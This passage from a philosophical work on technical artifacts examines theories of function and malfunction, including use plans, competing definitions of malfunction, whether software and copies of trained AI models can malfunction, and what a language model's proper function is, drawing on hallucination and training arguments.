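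Her charge has some force because the theory makes it very easy to count as a designer. Gardeners have discovered that beer keeps slugs off vegetables and have told one another about it, though no brewery promotes this use. They have a plan, beliefs that they can justify from experience, and an audience, so they meet the ICE conditions as well as any brewer does. The conditions alone therefore do not explain why catching slugs is only an accidental function of beer.

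Houkes accepts that the gardeners are designers when they do this. But societies divide labour between professional designers and everybody else, and give the professionals' plans a social and legal standing that other plans lack. Proper use follows a plan with that standing, even if another plan works just as well.

This preserves the distinction, but only by making proper function depend on a social arrangement outside the ICE conditions, and social arrangements were what Preston wanted to protect. The two sides still disagree about new products, where Houkes and Vermaas have the better case. If a recognised manufacturer launches a new kind of gadget and one arrives dead, the customer can demand a refund on the first day, without waiting for the factory to copy some that worked. A toolmaker working alone is a harder case. If she has told nobody about her plan, Houkes considers it a borderline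 case of design, and no institution supports it. Neither this theory nor Preston's gives a date on which a new use becomes a proper function, whether that use is catching slugs with beer or putting plates under flowerpots.

### The phone without a microphone

In *Malfunctioning*, the fifth chapter of *Technical Functions*, Houkes and Vermaas (2010) conclude that their account of malfunction relies heavily on their theory of using and designing and less on their theory of functions. The theory of functions contributes one point, that a justified belief can be false. In an example from de Ridder's *The (Alleged) Inherent Normativity of Technological Explanations* (2006), a practical joker has removed the microphone from a man's phone. The owner does not know this and has every reason to believe that the phone can carry his voice to his mother, so he justifiably ascribes that function to a phone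 that cannot perform it.

When he opens the phone and finds the microphone gone, he no longer believes that the phone has the capacity. Under the original conditions, he can then no longer ascribe the function to it, even though he now has the best reason to call it broken. De Ridder therefore amends the theory so that it is enough to believe that the item has *or should have* the capacity. An item should have the capacity if it would have had it without some interference, or if it ought to have it given what the designers communicated. For things that have worn out, it is enough to know that they used to have the capacity. De Ridder thinks these changes fit what Houkes and Vermaas say, though Houkes and Vermaas do not make them explicitly.

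The word "should" may seem to bring back the notion that needed explaining. De Ridder answers that designers in our society are generally competent and truthful, and face sanctions when they are not. Their word therefore supports claims about what an item ought to do, beyond what experience of the item supports. Suppose a car has always started in the morning and always lulled a child to sleep. If one day it does neither, the driver might say it ought to have done both, but the complaint about starting has stronger backing, and he could have made it on the day he bought the car.

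That is convincing for cars, whose makers can be held to their claims. It is less convincing for rafts and clay pots, whose first designers nobody remembers. Houkes suggests that generations of successful use have replaced the designer's assurance as evidence that the old plans work.

A plan can also fail when the artifact has lost none of its capacities. A car with an empty tank still has the capacity to drive, although it will not start. Houkes and Vermaas distinguish having a capacity from exercising it, and the use plan helps to show which conditions are needed to exercise it. The plan for driving, for example, includes checking the fuel. Millikan reaches a similar verdict on her unplugged lamp from the conditions in which earlier lamps worked, but a plan can specify the conditions even for a lamp that has no predecessors.

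The distinction needs a limit, because a car with no engine would also drive if somebody fitted one. One natural place to draw it is between steps the user is expected to take under the plan and repairs. A flat battery is a borderline case, because some drivers carry jump leads and can restart the car themselves.

### Leaded petrol

Houkes imagines a driver who trades in her old car for one that is identical except for its catalytic converter. She keeps filling it with leaded petrol, which clogs the converter, and the car runs badly. If the manual or the dealer told her to buy unleaded, she did not follow the plan for using the car. If she had no way of knowing, the makers communicated the plan badly, and she is not to blame.

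Changing the example shows two more faults. If she buys unleaded petrol as instructed, but the car runs badly because her converter, unlike the others, left the factory cracked, then her car is a defective item. If every car of the model runs badly on the fuel the manual recommends, then the plan is bad, even though the drivers are doing what the designers asked.

Inspecting the car will not always show whether the driver ignored the advice or never received it, because lead clogs the converter in the same way in both cases. The converter has already lost a capacity by the time a mechanic looks at it, so the mechanic has to ask the driver what she was told and what she did.

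The remedies differ as well. In the reconstruction by Vermaas and Houkes, a designer who sees that users are not reaching their goal can devise another plan, redesign the artifact or try again to communicate. None of these helps the owner of the cracked converter, who needs a replacement. When people depart from a plan, the remedy also depends on whether they misunderstood it or ignored it. The words "push" and "pull" on a door help people who want to open it correctly. Designers fit a mechanical closer for people who would leave the door open whatever the sign said.

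When a plan is bad, proper use is not rational, because following the designers' instructions is a poor way to reach the goal. Improper use can also be rational. One of the two philosophers vouches for soothing a baby with the monotonous noise of a blow-dryer, which is probably an improper use. Using a blow-dryer to dry one's hair in the shower is both improper and irrational.

In *Produced to Use*, Houkes and Vermaas attribute malfunction, "roughly speaking", to this gap between proper and effective use, which arises when designers make mistakes. They use "malfunction" broadly, to include whole types of artifact that never worked. In the narrow sense, only the car with the cracked converter has malfunctioned.

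On this account, if the toolmaker's design is sound but a joint is loose, her belief that the gadget can warm lids is justified but false, and the gadget has malfunctioned. If the battery is too weak because she made an understandable slip in a careful heat calculation, she is still justified in ascribing the function, and the fault lies in the design. If she never checked the battery, she is not justified in ascribing the function. Oddly, a customer with good reason to trust her might then be justified in ascribing it even though she is not.

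### The wire in the dryer

An engineer who takes a blow-dryer apart can see that the coiled wire heats the air and the fan moves it, without thinking about drying hair. Engineers usually think functions depend on physical structure, so a theory that relies on plans and testimony seems to add things they do not need. *Use Plans* (2020), a handbook chapter on the approach, discusses this criticism about components, along with the worry that people often respond to their immediate situation instead of carrying out a plan.

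The reply accepts the point for components but rejects it for the artifact as a whole. Given the dryer's structure, physics is enough to work out what the wire contributes, but not what the dryer is for. De Ridder discusses a similar gap in explanations of the Newcomen steam engine. An account of its boiler, valve and piston explains how the engine can drive a water pump, but if the engine can also tear things apart, the same account would explain that too. To say what the whole engine is for, one has to consider people's goals and actions.

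Components can have use plans of their own, which their makers communicate to other designers. The maker of the heating wire might tell dryer companies how much current it can take. Even the engineer with the dismantled dryer may be relying on a use plan without noticing. The wire also glows and adds weight, but she identifies heating as its function because she already knows what people do with dryers.

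### A product for everything

Vermaas and Houkes concede that their analysis seems to suit civil engineering and software less well, because designers in those fields may focus far more on what the object can do than on plans for using it. Phones and organisers with ever more features raise a related problem. Houkes and Vermaas observe that these products have a place in "many determinate use plans, or none clearly".

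Having many plans for using an artifact is manageable. Low-dose aspirin that does little for a headache is not defective, because its packet gives a plan for preventing clots. Having no clear plan is harder to deal with. Suppose a company advertises a phone as ready for whatever the day brings, and a buyer's photographs of receipts come out blurred. The instructions neither recommend this use nor warn against it. The camera may be faulty, badly designed, or good but never meant for small print.

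Comparing her phone with others of the same model can show whether it is worse, and a cracked lens is a defect whatever the phone is for. But if her phone is as good as the others, no designer's plan covers whether it should have coped with receipts. On the theory, she may have designed that plan herself, and the company never vouched for it. A company that sells phones, or general-purpose AI models, could then escape most complaints by never saying what its product is for. That cannot be right if its advertisements encourage people to try the product on everything.

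## When a failure counts as a malfunction, and whether software can have one

The buyer with the blurred receipts could not tell whether anything was wrong with her phone, because its makers never said what the camera was for. Even if they had promised that it could photograph receipts, she and the shop could still have argued about whether the blur was a malfunction. Her hand might have shaken, the kitchen might have been too dark, or every phone of that model might blur small print. Philosophers have tried to settle such arguments by defining malfunction exactly. Their definitions mostly give the same result for a broken phone or car but different results for software, and one implies that a copy of a program can never malfunction.

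### Events, states and reasons

A malfunction, according to Baker (2009), in *The Metaphysics of Malfunction*, is an event that meets two conditions:

- The artifact fails to perform its intended function, and the function is one that it is physically possible to perform.
- The failure occurs when a competent operator tries to use the artifact for that function, under the conditions for which its designers made it.

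These conditions exclude several failures that people would hesitate to call malfunctions. A computer is not malfunctioning when a two-year-old can't get it to work, nor is a car that has run out of petrol. Baker also excludes an amulet's failure to protect its owner and harm her enemies because, although she accepts that this is the amulet's function, nothing could perform it. Perpetual motion machines, which people tried to build for centuries, are excluded for the same reason.

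Baker seems to use "physically possible" to mean that the laws of nature allow something to do the job. If it meant possible for this particular item in its present state, nothing broken could malfunction. The toolmaker's gadget with the weak battery malfunctions on her definition, because the laws of nature allow a device to warm a jar lid. She counts defective design as a source of malfunction, along with unsuitable materials (a key of soft metal), defective materials (mortar with too much sand in it) and damage (the puncture in the space shuttle *Columbia* during its launch). Her definition therefore covers many cases of misdesign as well as malfunctions in the narrow sense.

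Her example of defective design is the Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could explode in a collision, but it does not fit the definition well. The Pinto drove much as other cars did, and its tank held petrol until the crash. The explosion counts as a malfunction only if the tank's function included holding petrol during a crash, and if crashes were among the conditions the designers had in mind. That may be fair for fuel tanks. The definition would be harder to apply to a car that drove well while its heater slowly poisoned the passengers, because the car would be doing everything a car is for.

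Baker defines a malfunction as an event, so an umbrella with a snapped rib has not malfunctioned while it hangs in the hall. *Malfunctioning Artifacts* (Toyoshima and Jansen, 2025) includes two definitions by the philosopher Ludger Jansen, one that covers the umbrella in the hall and another that covers it in the rain. A thing *has a malfunction* if its function is to do something in a certain situation but it would not do it in that situation because it lacks the standing ability (the "disposition") to do so. It *is malfunctioning* if it is in that situation now and does not do the thing. A car with a fuel-soaked ignition plug has a malfunction while it sits in the garage overnight, and it is malfunctioning when its owner tries to start it in the morning.

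Whether a car's failure to drive counts as a malfunction depends on the situation. A car chained to a massive block of concrete is not malfunctioning when it fails to drive off, because no car has the function of driving off in that situation.

Toyoshima and Jansen explain why the distinction is a problem for Basic Formal Ontology, an international standard for classifying things in databases. The standard treats a function as a kind of disposition that depends on a thing's physical makeup. If the car's function of driving were simply its ability to drive, fuel on the spark plug would remove both, and the car would have no function left to fail at. Cummins's theory has the same problem with a can opener that cannot open cans.

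Jansen's definition of "malfunctioning now" is surprisingly easy to meet. A sound anti-aircraft missile can miss its target in the situation it was built for. Taken literally, the definition then counts the missile as malfunctioning while it flies past, even though it has no malfunction. The car example doesn't reveal this possibility because the wet plug explains both the car's lack of an ability and its failure to start.

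Franssen's *The normativity of artefacts* (2006) defines malfunction in terms of reasons for action instead of failed functions. On this definition, a malfunctioning iron has features that give a person who wants clothes ironed a reason not to iron with it. The reason applies only to ironing, so a burnt-out iron can still make a good paperweight.

The reason need not be conclusive. A bank robber whose gun has jammed may still succeed by waving it about. Only someone who definitely wants to fire a bullet has a conclusive reason to leave the gun at home. Franssen adds conditions about the user and the circumstances, which he takes from the idea of a use plan. A twelve-year-old has a good reason not to drive to school, but that does not make the car faulty. Similarly, being unable to measure the temperature of an oven does not make a clinical thermometer faulty.

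This definition explains why people care whether a thing malfunctions, but it is too broad. A cheap drill may work exactly as its makers intended and still take twice as long as another drill, which is a reason not to use it. The definition doesn't distinguish this poor drill from a broken one. To tell them apart, a repairer would want to know whether other drills of the same make are just as slow.

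### The camera, the oven and the car

Floridi and colleagues build that comparison into their definition of dysfunction. A copy dysfunctions if and only if it performs its function less reliably or less effectively than one justifiably expects of copies of its type. A starter motor with a few missing teeth is unreliable because it usually starts the car but fails when the gap lines up with the flywheel. An old, cracked windscreen wiper is ineffective because it moves every time but leaves the glass streaked. They present the definition as a working sketch and don't explain what makes an expectation justified.

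They call the other kind of malfunction misfunction, in which a thing can do its job but also does something harmful. Their example is a film camera that its maker recalled because it overheated. The pictures were fine, but the photographer might get burnt. The exact definitions differ for copies and types:

- **A copy** misfunctions if and only if using it produces a certain side effect, the side effect gives people a reason not to use it, and normal copies of the same type do not produce it.
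- **A type** misfunctions if and only if using its copies typically produces a certain side effect, the side effect gives people a reason not to use them, and there could in principle be a comparable type with the same function and without the side effect.

A camera is supposed to take pictures without burning anyone. Floridi and colleagues treat this demand as a constraint on how the camera performs its function. One could object that it is part of the function, so a camera that burns people is failing at its job, and misfunction is only dysfunction under an incomplete description. They reply that the list of such demands would never end, because a camera is also supposed to take pictures without producing smoke, foul smells or distracting noises, and without interfering with other appliances. The reply is sensible, and it classifies the Pinto better than Baker's definition does, because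 the car performed its function but violated a constraint on how cars should perform it.

The repair also depends on whether the fault is in one copy or the whole type. If one camera overheats and the others don't, some part of it is probably not doing what it should, and a technician can replace that part. Similarly, a water heater that leaks carbon monoxide often has a dysfunctional seal. If every camera of that type overheats, a repairer has no working one to copy, and the maker has to recall them all. The gas oven that scorched the floor is another case of type misfunction, which is a form of misdesign in the terms used for the hospital model.

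Petrol cars pollute as a side effect, but people don't normally call that a malfunction. The pollution is a reason not to drive, so Franssen's definition would seem to count every petrol car as malfunctioning. Requiring a decisive reason not to drive would exclude the polluting car, but it would also exclude a car with a horrible squeal, which everyone agrees has something wrong with it even though its owner keeps driving it.

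Floridi and colleagues solve the problem by asking whether the effect is avoidable. Cars can run without squealing, ovens can cook without scorching the floor, and cameras can take photographs without burning anyone, but burning petrol inevitably pollutes. An alternative counts only if it is about as useful and people can get it without extraordinary effort, so a clean car that nobody can refuel does not show that exhaust fumes are avoidable. In 2014 they expected cleaner cars to become widely available and accepted that pollution might then become a misfunction.

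A car in a garage could therefore begin to misfunction because of what other companies have started to sell. This sounds odd if misfunction is a physical condition of the car, but less so if it is a comparison, and Floridi and colleagues say that the comparison would change, rather than the car. This matters for products that improve quickly, because a side effect that nobody could avoid last year may be a design fault in the same product this year.

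### A program that adds

Software seems to malfunction all the time. Floridi and colleagues nevertheless argue that copies of software cannot malfunction, and they have something specific in mind by a copy, namely one particular executable file, such as the file that starts Skype on somebody's laptop. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. A copy dysfunctions only if it performs worse than one may expect of its type, and it misfunctions only if it has a harmful side effect that normal copies lack.
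2. All copies of a piece of software carry out the same program, so they perform alike unless the hardware fails.
3. If one copy performs worse than the others, the fault is therefore in the hardware that runs it.
4. If all the copies perform badly, none is worse than its type, and the fault is in the design they share.
5. Every failure is therefore a hardware fault or a design error, and no copy of the software malfunctions.

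Suppose a programmer means to write a program that multiplies two whole numbers but accidentally writes one that adds them. Given 3 and 5, it returns 8 instead of 15. Floridi and colleagues say that, strictly, we should judge each copy of the program by the function it computes, which is addition. By that standard, every copy works perfectly and the mistake is the programmer's.

It is strange to judge the program as an adder when nobody wanted one. Floridi and colleagues can answer that each level sets the standard only for the one below, and that the mistake lies between the specification and the program. That answer is coherent, but it makes their conclusion much less surprising. If a copy can go wrong only by departing from its program, and only a hardware fault can make it do so, then those assumptions alone rule out malfunctioning software.

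The other definitions lead to a different conclusion because none of them compares one copy with another. The program malfunctions on Baker's definition because a competent user tries to multiply, multiplication is physically possible, and the answer is wrong. It also malfunctions on Franssen's, because anyone who wants to multiply has an excellent reason not to use it. If the programmer's intention determines the program's function, the program has a malfunction in Jansen's sense too, even when nobody is running it. This extends the definition, since Toyoshima and Jansen set software aside. Whichever definition is used, the repair is to correct the program and send all the users a new version.

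Floridi and colleagues allow software to misfunction as a type, in what they call a loose sense. They imagine a version of Microsoft Word that restarts whenever a user switches from a left-to-right language to a right-to-left one and then indents the text. Another word processor, OpenOffice Writer, does the same job without restarting, so the restarts are avoidable and this version of Word misfunctions.

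A referee asked what would happen if Word were the only word processor. The reply was that it could be compared with a possible word processor that meets the same general requirements. This makes the test very easy to pass, because for almost any bug there is a possible program without it. In the case of cars, pollution could count against a petrol car only once clean cars were available at a reasonable cost.

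They also discuss a correct program that fails because the compiler translated it wrongly, which looks like a failure of neither the hardware nor the program's design. They answer that the compiler is software too, and the design error is in the compiler. That may well be right, but the same answer could be given in every awkward case, because there is usually another program in which to look for the error.

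Millikan holds that members of any category defined by function can be defective. Floridi and colleagues conclude that if software has functions and its copies cannot be defective, she is wrong, and software is not an artifact in the sense that screwdrivers are. This conclusion depends on the claim that only broken hardware can make one copy worse than another.

### What engineers control

In *Can't Software Malfunction?*, de Haas and Houkes (2025) argue that that claim rests on two false assumptions, which they find throughout the literature on software engineering. The first, *complete control*, is that the software lets the engineer determine everything the machine does. The second, *self-containedness*, is that the software is a complete unit whose behaviour does not depend on things outside it.

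Engineers lack complete control over software because it has become too complex for any technique to find every fault reliably. Software also depends on the many people and programs that take part in creating and running it. Its performance can therefore vary, often for the worse, even when no hardware has failed and nobody has made a design error.

The point about complete control is a good objection to how Floridi and colleagues assign responsibility. Blaming the designer for every design error would give software engineers wider duties than the makers of other artifacts have, which seems harsh when no available method could have found the error. But the objection does not show that the failure was something other than a design error, because an error that goes unnoticed, like a misprint that careful proofreaders miss, is still an error.

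Self-containedness matters more to the argument because step 2 depends on it. In the earlier example, a hospital runs one ranking model on four servers. Some hospitals record temperatures in Celsius and others in Fahrenheit, so the developers included a setting for the unit. A technician sets up three servers correctly but chooses the wrong unit on the fourth. That server reads a feverish patient's 39 degrees Celsius as 39 degrees Fahrenheit, barely above freezing, and its rankings are nonsense. Yet all its chips work, its program is the same one that works on the other three servers, and offering a choice of units was a reasonable design.

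The fourth installation performs worse than one may expect of its type, which is what dysfunction means. Floridi and colleagues discuss a similar case, the squealing car. They say the cause may be a slipping belt, which may slip because the tensioner is badly adjusted. A badly adjusted car can malfunction even if nobody broke or misdesigned a part, and it is hard to see why a badly adjusted installation should be different.

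They could reply that the setting is not part of the software copy, which is only the executable file. That file is identical on all four servers. But if a copy is defined to exclude everything that could make it differ from other copies, it is trivially true that copies never differ. People who run software usually think of a copy as the whole installation, including its settings and the machine it runs on. A copy in that sense can malfunction, and technicians can fix it without changing the design.

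Whether a missing safeguard is a design error depends on how likely the mistake was and how much the safeguard would have cost. Perhaps the developers should have made the program reject a body temperature of 39 degrees Fahrenheit, and a good reviewer would suggest it. But a car maker could also fit a device that detects a loose belt, and leaving it out does not make every loose belt a design error.

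### The deleted start-up file

The EVE Online bug, which Floridi and colleagues use to show that software copies do not misfunction, is a useful test of these arguments because the company published a detailed account of it. In *About the boot.ini issue*, Thorsteinsson (2007), the director of the game's software group, dates the release to 5 December 2007, not 2008. When he wrote six days later, fewer than 215 affected users had contacted the company, far short of several thousand, though more may have had the problem without reporting it.

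The company was sending players a graphics upgrade for the game. An installer script had to replace a small file called boot.ini in the game's folder by deleting the old file and copying in a new one. The script first set the game's folder as the place to work, and its author assumed that all later commands would apply to that folder. The copy command did, but the delete command needed the file's full location. Without it, the delete command looked in the top-level folder of the drive, where Windows kept a start-up file also called boot.ini.

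The tests did not reveal the mistake. The developers had switched to the installer late in the project because it shrank the download from about 866 to 584 megabytes, and they had little time to test the result. Their computers were also too similar. Windows could recover from losing the file if it was on the first partition, or section, of the start-up drive, and most of the company's computers seem to have been set up that way. Thorsteinsson installed the upgrade himself on the evening of the release, restarted his computer and saw nothing wrong.

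According to Floridi and colleagues, no single copy misfunctioned. The bug was an error in the design, so every copy had it, and there were no normal copies without the harmful effect. Thorsteinsson's account supports the claim that every copy had the error, but not that every copy had the harmful effect. Some computers started after the upgrade and others did not, although they had the same script and nothing was wrong with the hardware.

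Whether a copy misfunctions then depends on how one describes the side effect. If the effect is that the script deletes a Windows file, the copies are alike and none misfunctions. If the effect is that the computer won't start, a copy on an affected computer meets all three conditions for misfunction, because copies elsewhere did no such harm. The definition doesn't specify which description to use.

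The incident is evidence against self-containedness, because the upgrade's effect on a computer depended on how its drive was partitioned. But it is poor evidence that software can fail without a design error, because the script was wrong on every computer, including those that recovered.

Buda and colleagues have a related complaint about the reply by de Haas and Houkes, who partly blame the Windows engineers for letting another program delete the file. They agree that the two assumptions are no longer valid, but point out that this reading only moves responsibility from one group of software engineers to another. Giving up the assumptions may therefore not be enough.

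The rejoinder works against this example, because if Windows should have refused the deletion, there were two design errors instead of one. It does not work against the hospital's fourth server, where the fault was a technician's choice of setting. Moving blame is not always a mistake, since blame can belong in more than one place. Thorsteinsson wondered why Windows left the file unprotected but declined to blame Microsoft for his company's mistake. He also noted that the installer's documentation said the location "should" be complete when it *must* be, which brings in a third group, those responsible for the documentation. In a short notice about their paper, Understanding Software's *Publication* (2025), de Haas and Houkes conclude that questions about what failed, why, and who could have foreseen it generally have no single clear answer.

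Buda and colleagues prefer to change the standard by which people judge software. In their view, the designer's specification is not final. Programmers, owners, policy makers and ordinary users all help determine what counts as correct, and a use that nobody foresaw is not yet an error. Tatsuo Horiuchi, a retired man in Japan, began to paint pictures in the spreadsheet program Excel, and its developers later promoted his technique and released better drawing tools. A student in Manila made unforeseen use of macros, small programs that serve as office tools, to spread the ILOVEYOU virus. The makers responded by blocking macros from the Internet by default.

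A system displays what Buda and colleagues call a *pragmatic miscomputation* when it allows a use that its specification explicitly forbids. This definition works well for the painter, since nobody wants to call his landscapes a software failure. It is less convincing for the virus, because the specification had not forbidden that use of macros when the virus began to spread. By this definition, the computers that ran the virus did not miscompute, though most of their owners would have said that something had gone badly wrong.

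### Easy questions, asked more than once

Trained models complicate the comparison between copies because even a sound copy may answer the same question differently each time. Buda and colleagues mention image generators that produce several pictures from one request, and ask what it would mean for such a system to compute wrongly. Step 2 of the argument about software therefore has to say that copies of a trained model may give different answers but should all be right equally often.

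*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests how often the best models answer easy questions correctly. One of its 544 questions shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter in each word of a neon sign. The questions come in families of four close variants. Each family grew from a question that at least one of five models had answered wrongly at least once in four tries, so the results are weak evidence of how often models fail in everyday use. They do show how a model behaves on questions that people find simple and models sometimes get wrong.

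The five best of the 18 models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required a model to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants, the average for those five fell to 85.8 per cent, with scores ranging from 80.5 to 92.4. All five scored 100 per cent when one success among the tries and variants was enough, so they were evidently able to do these tasks but did not always do them.

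Such a drop does not require a hidden defect. If a system is right 97 per cent of the time and its errors fall at random, it will get four answers in a row right about 89 per cent of the time (0.97⁴ ≈ 0.89). If it got the same few questions wrong every time, its consistency score would stay near 97 per cent. The drop therefore suggests that many of the errors are scattered over questions the model usually gets right.

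Whether a model solves a problem can also depend on how the problem is worded. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) reports results for 21 models that were given several wordings of the problems in *GSM8K*, a well-known set of school mathematics problems. The median model got 18 per cent of the problems it had solved in the original wording wrong in at least one other wording. Of the problems it had got wrong in the original wording, the median model solved 64 per cent in at least one other.

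Kelly and colleagues use "reliability" to mean consistently correct answers and exclude server stability. Suppose the servers work properly and every copy of a model is equally inconsistent. If a user shows one copy the picture of the mugs and it gives the wrong number, has that copy malfunctioned?

On Baker's definition, the model has malfunctioned, at least if its intended function includes answering questions like this one correctly. The user is competent, the picture is clear, and counting mugs is physically possible. It doesn't matter that every other copy fails just as often. But by the same reasoning, a sound missile malfunctions whenever it misses a target it was built to hit. One could avoid this by describing the function as a rate, such as answering 97 per cent of easy questions correctly. A single wrong answer would then not be a failure, and whether the model had malfunctioned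 would depend on a number that the developers may never have stated.

Jansen's two definitions give different results for this case. The copy is malfunctioning when it gives the wrong number, because it is in the right situation and does not do what it is for. But it does not clearly *have* a malfunction, because it is able to count the mugs and does so on most other tries. Someone who thinks that a proper ability to count must work every time would say that the copy lacks the ability and so has a malfunction too. Few people could meet that standard with long columns of figures.

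The model also malfunctions under Franssen's definition, though how much this matters depends on the user's plans. An office that wants a model to read thousands of meters unchecked has a strong reason not to use one that is right 97 times in 100, while someone who will look at each picture anyway has only a weak reason. The definition requires only some reason not to use the model, so both can call it a malfunctioning meter reader, just as both could complain about the polluting car.

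Only Floridi and colleagues' definition of dysfunction gives the answer no, because the copy is exactly as reliable as other copies of its type, and a shared weakness belongs to the design. They describe dysfunction more loosely at the start of their paper, as a copy's failure to do what it is supposed to do, even if only sometimes, which would cover the mugs. But their exact definition replaces this description with a comparison to other copies of the same type. Their treatment of a badly designed pen shows that they intend this comparison, since they hold that such a pen writes as well as one can expect of its type, "namely, badly".

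A customer might protest that she was justified in expecting more, because she had read that these models solve research problems in mathematics and reasonably assumed that they could count mugs. If her expectation sets the standard, all the copies fall short. Floridi and colleagues leave room for something like this, since they allow people to judge a whole type as a specimen of a wider one. The 18 models differ enough for such comparisons. When the measure changed from getting a family of questions right at least once to getting it right consistently, the best model's score fell by 7.6 percentage points and the worst one's by 80.1. By that comparison, the worst model is a poor specimen of a current AI model, but the best one cannot be, even though it still makes elementary mistakes.

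Answering no is more useful to anyone who has to fix the problem. Calling the wrong number a malfunction of this copy suggests reloading it or moving to another server, and neither would help. The inconsistency is in the model itself, so a remedy has to change the model or the way people use it, for example by checking its answers. Whether the inconsistency is also misdesign depends on what the specification required and, if we borrow the test for polluting cars, on whether comparable models do better. Kelly and colleagues found that some do, so some of the inconsistency is avoidable now. They also found that 73 per cent of the wrong answers involved visual perception, where letting a model reason for longer helped much less than it did with text, so some of the inconsistency may not yet be avoidable.

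A particular copy of a model can still malfunction in the narrow sense, through damaged weights or a wrong setting, but one wrong answer is weak evidence of it. Suppose sound copies get 3 per cent of easy questions wrong and a damaged copy gets 10 per cent wrong. On a test of 20 such questions, the damaged copy would make at most one mistake about 39 per cent of the time, and a sound copy would make two or more about 12 per cent of the time. On a test of 300, a sound copy would make about 9 mistakes on average and the damaged one about 30, a difference large enough for a technician to act on.

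## What a trained model is supposed to do

A museum is writing a label for a portrait of a little-known botanist. An assistant asks a chatbot for the botanist's date of birth, and it replies "14 May 1851" with no sign of doubt. The parish register has 2 September 1848. If every copy of the model is equally likely to get this wrong, the copy that answered has not malfunctioned in the narrow sense. Whether anything else went wrong depends on what the model was supposed to do, and there are at least four candidates:

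- It should predict the next token. (In AI, a token is a word or part of a word, and has nothing to do with the philosophers' "token".) Theories that base function on history support this standard if the first stage of training is the history that counts.
- It should do what later training rewarded. The same theories support this if recent selection can add to or replace older selection, as when a pottery kept making plates because gardeners bought them.
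- It should do what the developer's published specification requires. Theories based on designers' intentions support this, and so does Turner's view that a specification has jurisdiction over the artifact.
- It should do what a deployer or user plans to do with it. Houkes and Vermaas support this if the person has good grounds for expecting the plan to work.

The false date is a success by the first standard and a failure by the third. The other two need more work.

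### A likely date

In the first stage of training, called pre-training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. According to *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025), how the weights are adjusted depends on how probable a token is given the words before it. If the most likely continuation is false, pre-training does nothing to discourage it. After "was born on", a date is much more likely than "I have no idea", so the botanist's false birthday is a good continuation by this standard.

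Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that one should expect such errors even if the training text contains no mistakes. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out one that is missing from its training text. The share of birthdays that appear exactly once in the text gives a rough estimate of how many are missing. If one birthday in five appears only once, a well-calibrated pre-trained model should get at least about one in five wrong.

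Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024), in *ChatGPT is bullshit*, object to calling such answers hallucinations. They prefer "bullshit", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech by someone who doesn't care whether it is true. In a Scientific American article, *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, they write that ChatGPT "never tries to represent the world". On this view, a wrong date isn't a failed attempt to represent the world, so nothing has malfunctioned.

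They give two reasons, and only the second supports that conclusion. The first is that the program cannot be concerned with truth. A thermometer cannot be concerned with truth either, but it is still wrong if it reads 30°C in a snowdrift. The second is that people designed the program to produce text that looks true, whether or not it is. If that is the program's only function, the date is a success. But anyone who thinks later training changed the program's function can reject this reason.

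### Play-Doh and WD-40

Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, argue that later training changed what large language models (LLMs) are supposed to do. They compare LLMs to Play-Doh, which was originally a wallpaper cleaner. When children began playing with it, the manufacturer added colours and moulds and sold it as a toy, which made it one. They contrast this with WD-40, which its makers developed to displace water from machine parts and many people now use as a lubricant. They find little evidence that the company has altered the basic product to lubricate better, and conclude that it is still just a water displacer.

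Language models have been compared to Play-Doh because developers first optimise them to predict text and then optimise them again to answer questions, give advice and make jokes. Anyone who says a model only predicts tokens has to explain why it counts as predicting at all, since at the lowest level it only multiplies numbers. It is a predictor because training optimised it for prediction, and by the same reasoning later training can make it a system that answers questions.

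They also argue that the narrower description, that a model predicts tokens, explains too little. If developers train one model to answer questions about baseball and another to give baking advice, the description fits both. It doesn't explain why the first is good at answering questions about 1970s pitchers and bad at telling someone how to whisk an egg.

These are good arguments against the word "just", but the verdict on WD-40 is harder to accept. On Preston's theory, if the company keeps making WD-40 because people buy it as a lubricant, lubricating is a proper function of the cans now on sale, even if the formula has never changed. The same disagreement could arise over a model. Suppose a company stops retraining an old model but keeps installing new copies because customers use it to translate. On Preston's theory, translating would be a proper function of the new copies, but Grzankowski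 and colleagues would presumably say that people are only using a question-answerer as a translator.

### Answers that people ranked

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) ask whether the internal states of a model trained only on text can be about the world. They require that a state carry information about something in the world and that selection have favoured the state because it carried that information. A model trained on text can meet the first condition indirectly, because the people who wrote the text had interacted with the world. Most people likewise can think about enriched uranium even though they know of it only second-hand.

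Later training can satisfy the second. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank several of a model's answers to the same question by criteria such as truthfulness, helpfulness and harmlessness. Developers train another model to predict these rankings and use its scores as the reward. If true answers score higher because they are true, training favours whatever in the model helps it get the facts right, and the model acquires the function of producing true answers. On this account, the botanist's birthday is a failure, no matter how likely it was as a continuation.

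Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, doubts that pre-training gives a model functions concerning the world. He also finds it odd that later training should make the difference, since he considers it a fairly marginal procedure and not the reason models are so impressive. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that this misunderstands why they appeal to later training. The reply seems right, because a process can set the standard a thing should meet without being the source of its capability. For example, setting a ship's clock to Greenwich time determines which time it is supposed to show, even though this takes only a minute and nearly all the work of making the clock goes into the movement.

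Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, objects that a model's history of selection connects it to the world only indirectly, through the people who ranked its answers. An indirect connection can be enough, since a factory can calibrate a thermometer against a reference thermometer and never put it in ice. But the thermometer will have any error that the reference has. A person ranking answers about an obscure botanist probably can't tell which date is true, and will prefer the answer that looks right. For such questions truth made no difference to the reward, so it is unclear whether training gave the model the function of being right or of seeming right to the raters.

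### Selection without offspring

All this assumes that training is a kind of selection, which is open to doubt because training repeatedly adjusts one set of weights. Nothing reproduces and no rivals die out. Can openers, by contrast, got their function because some openers led factories to make more like them and others did not. A trained model therefore doesn't seem to get a function by Millikan's first route.

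Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, treat training as artificial selection. They think the crucial difference from evolution in nature is that mutations are random, whereas training moves the weights in the direction that reduces the error. This difference doesn't seem to matter for artifacts, since a factory may also improve its can openers on purpose.

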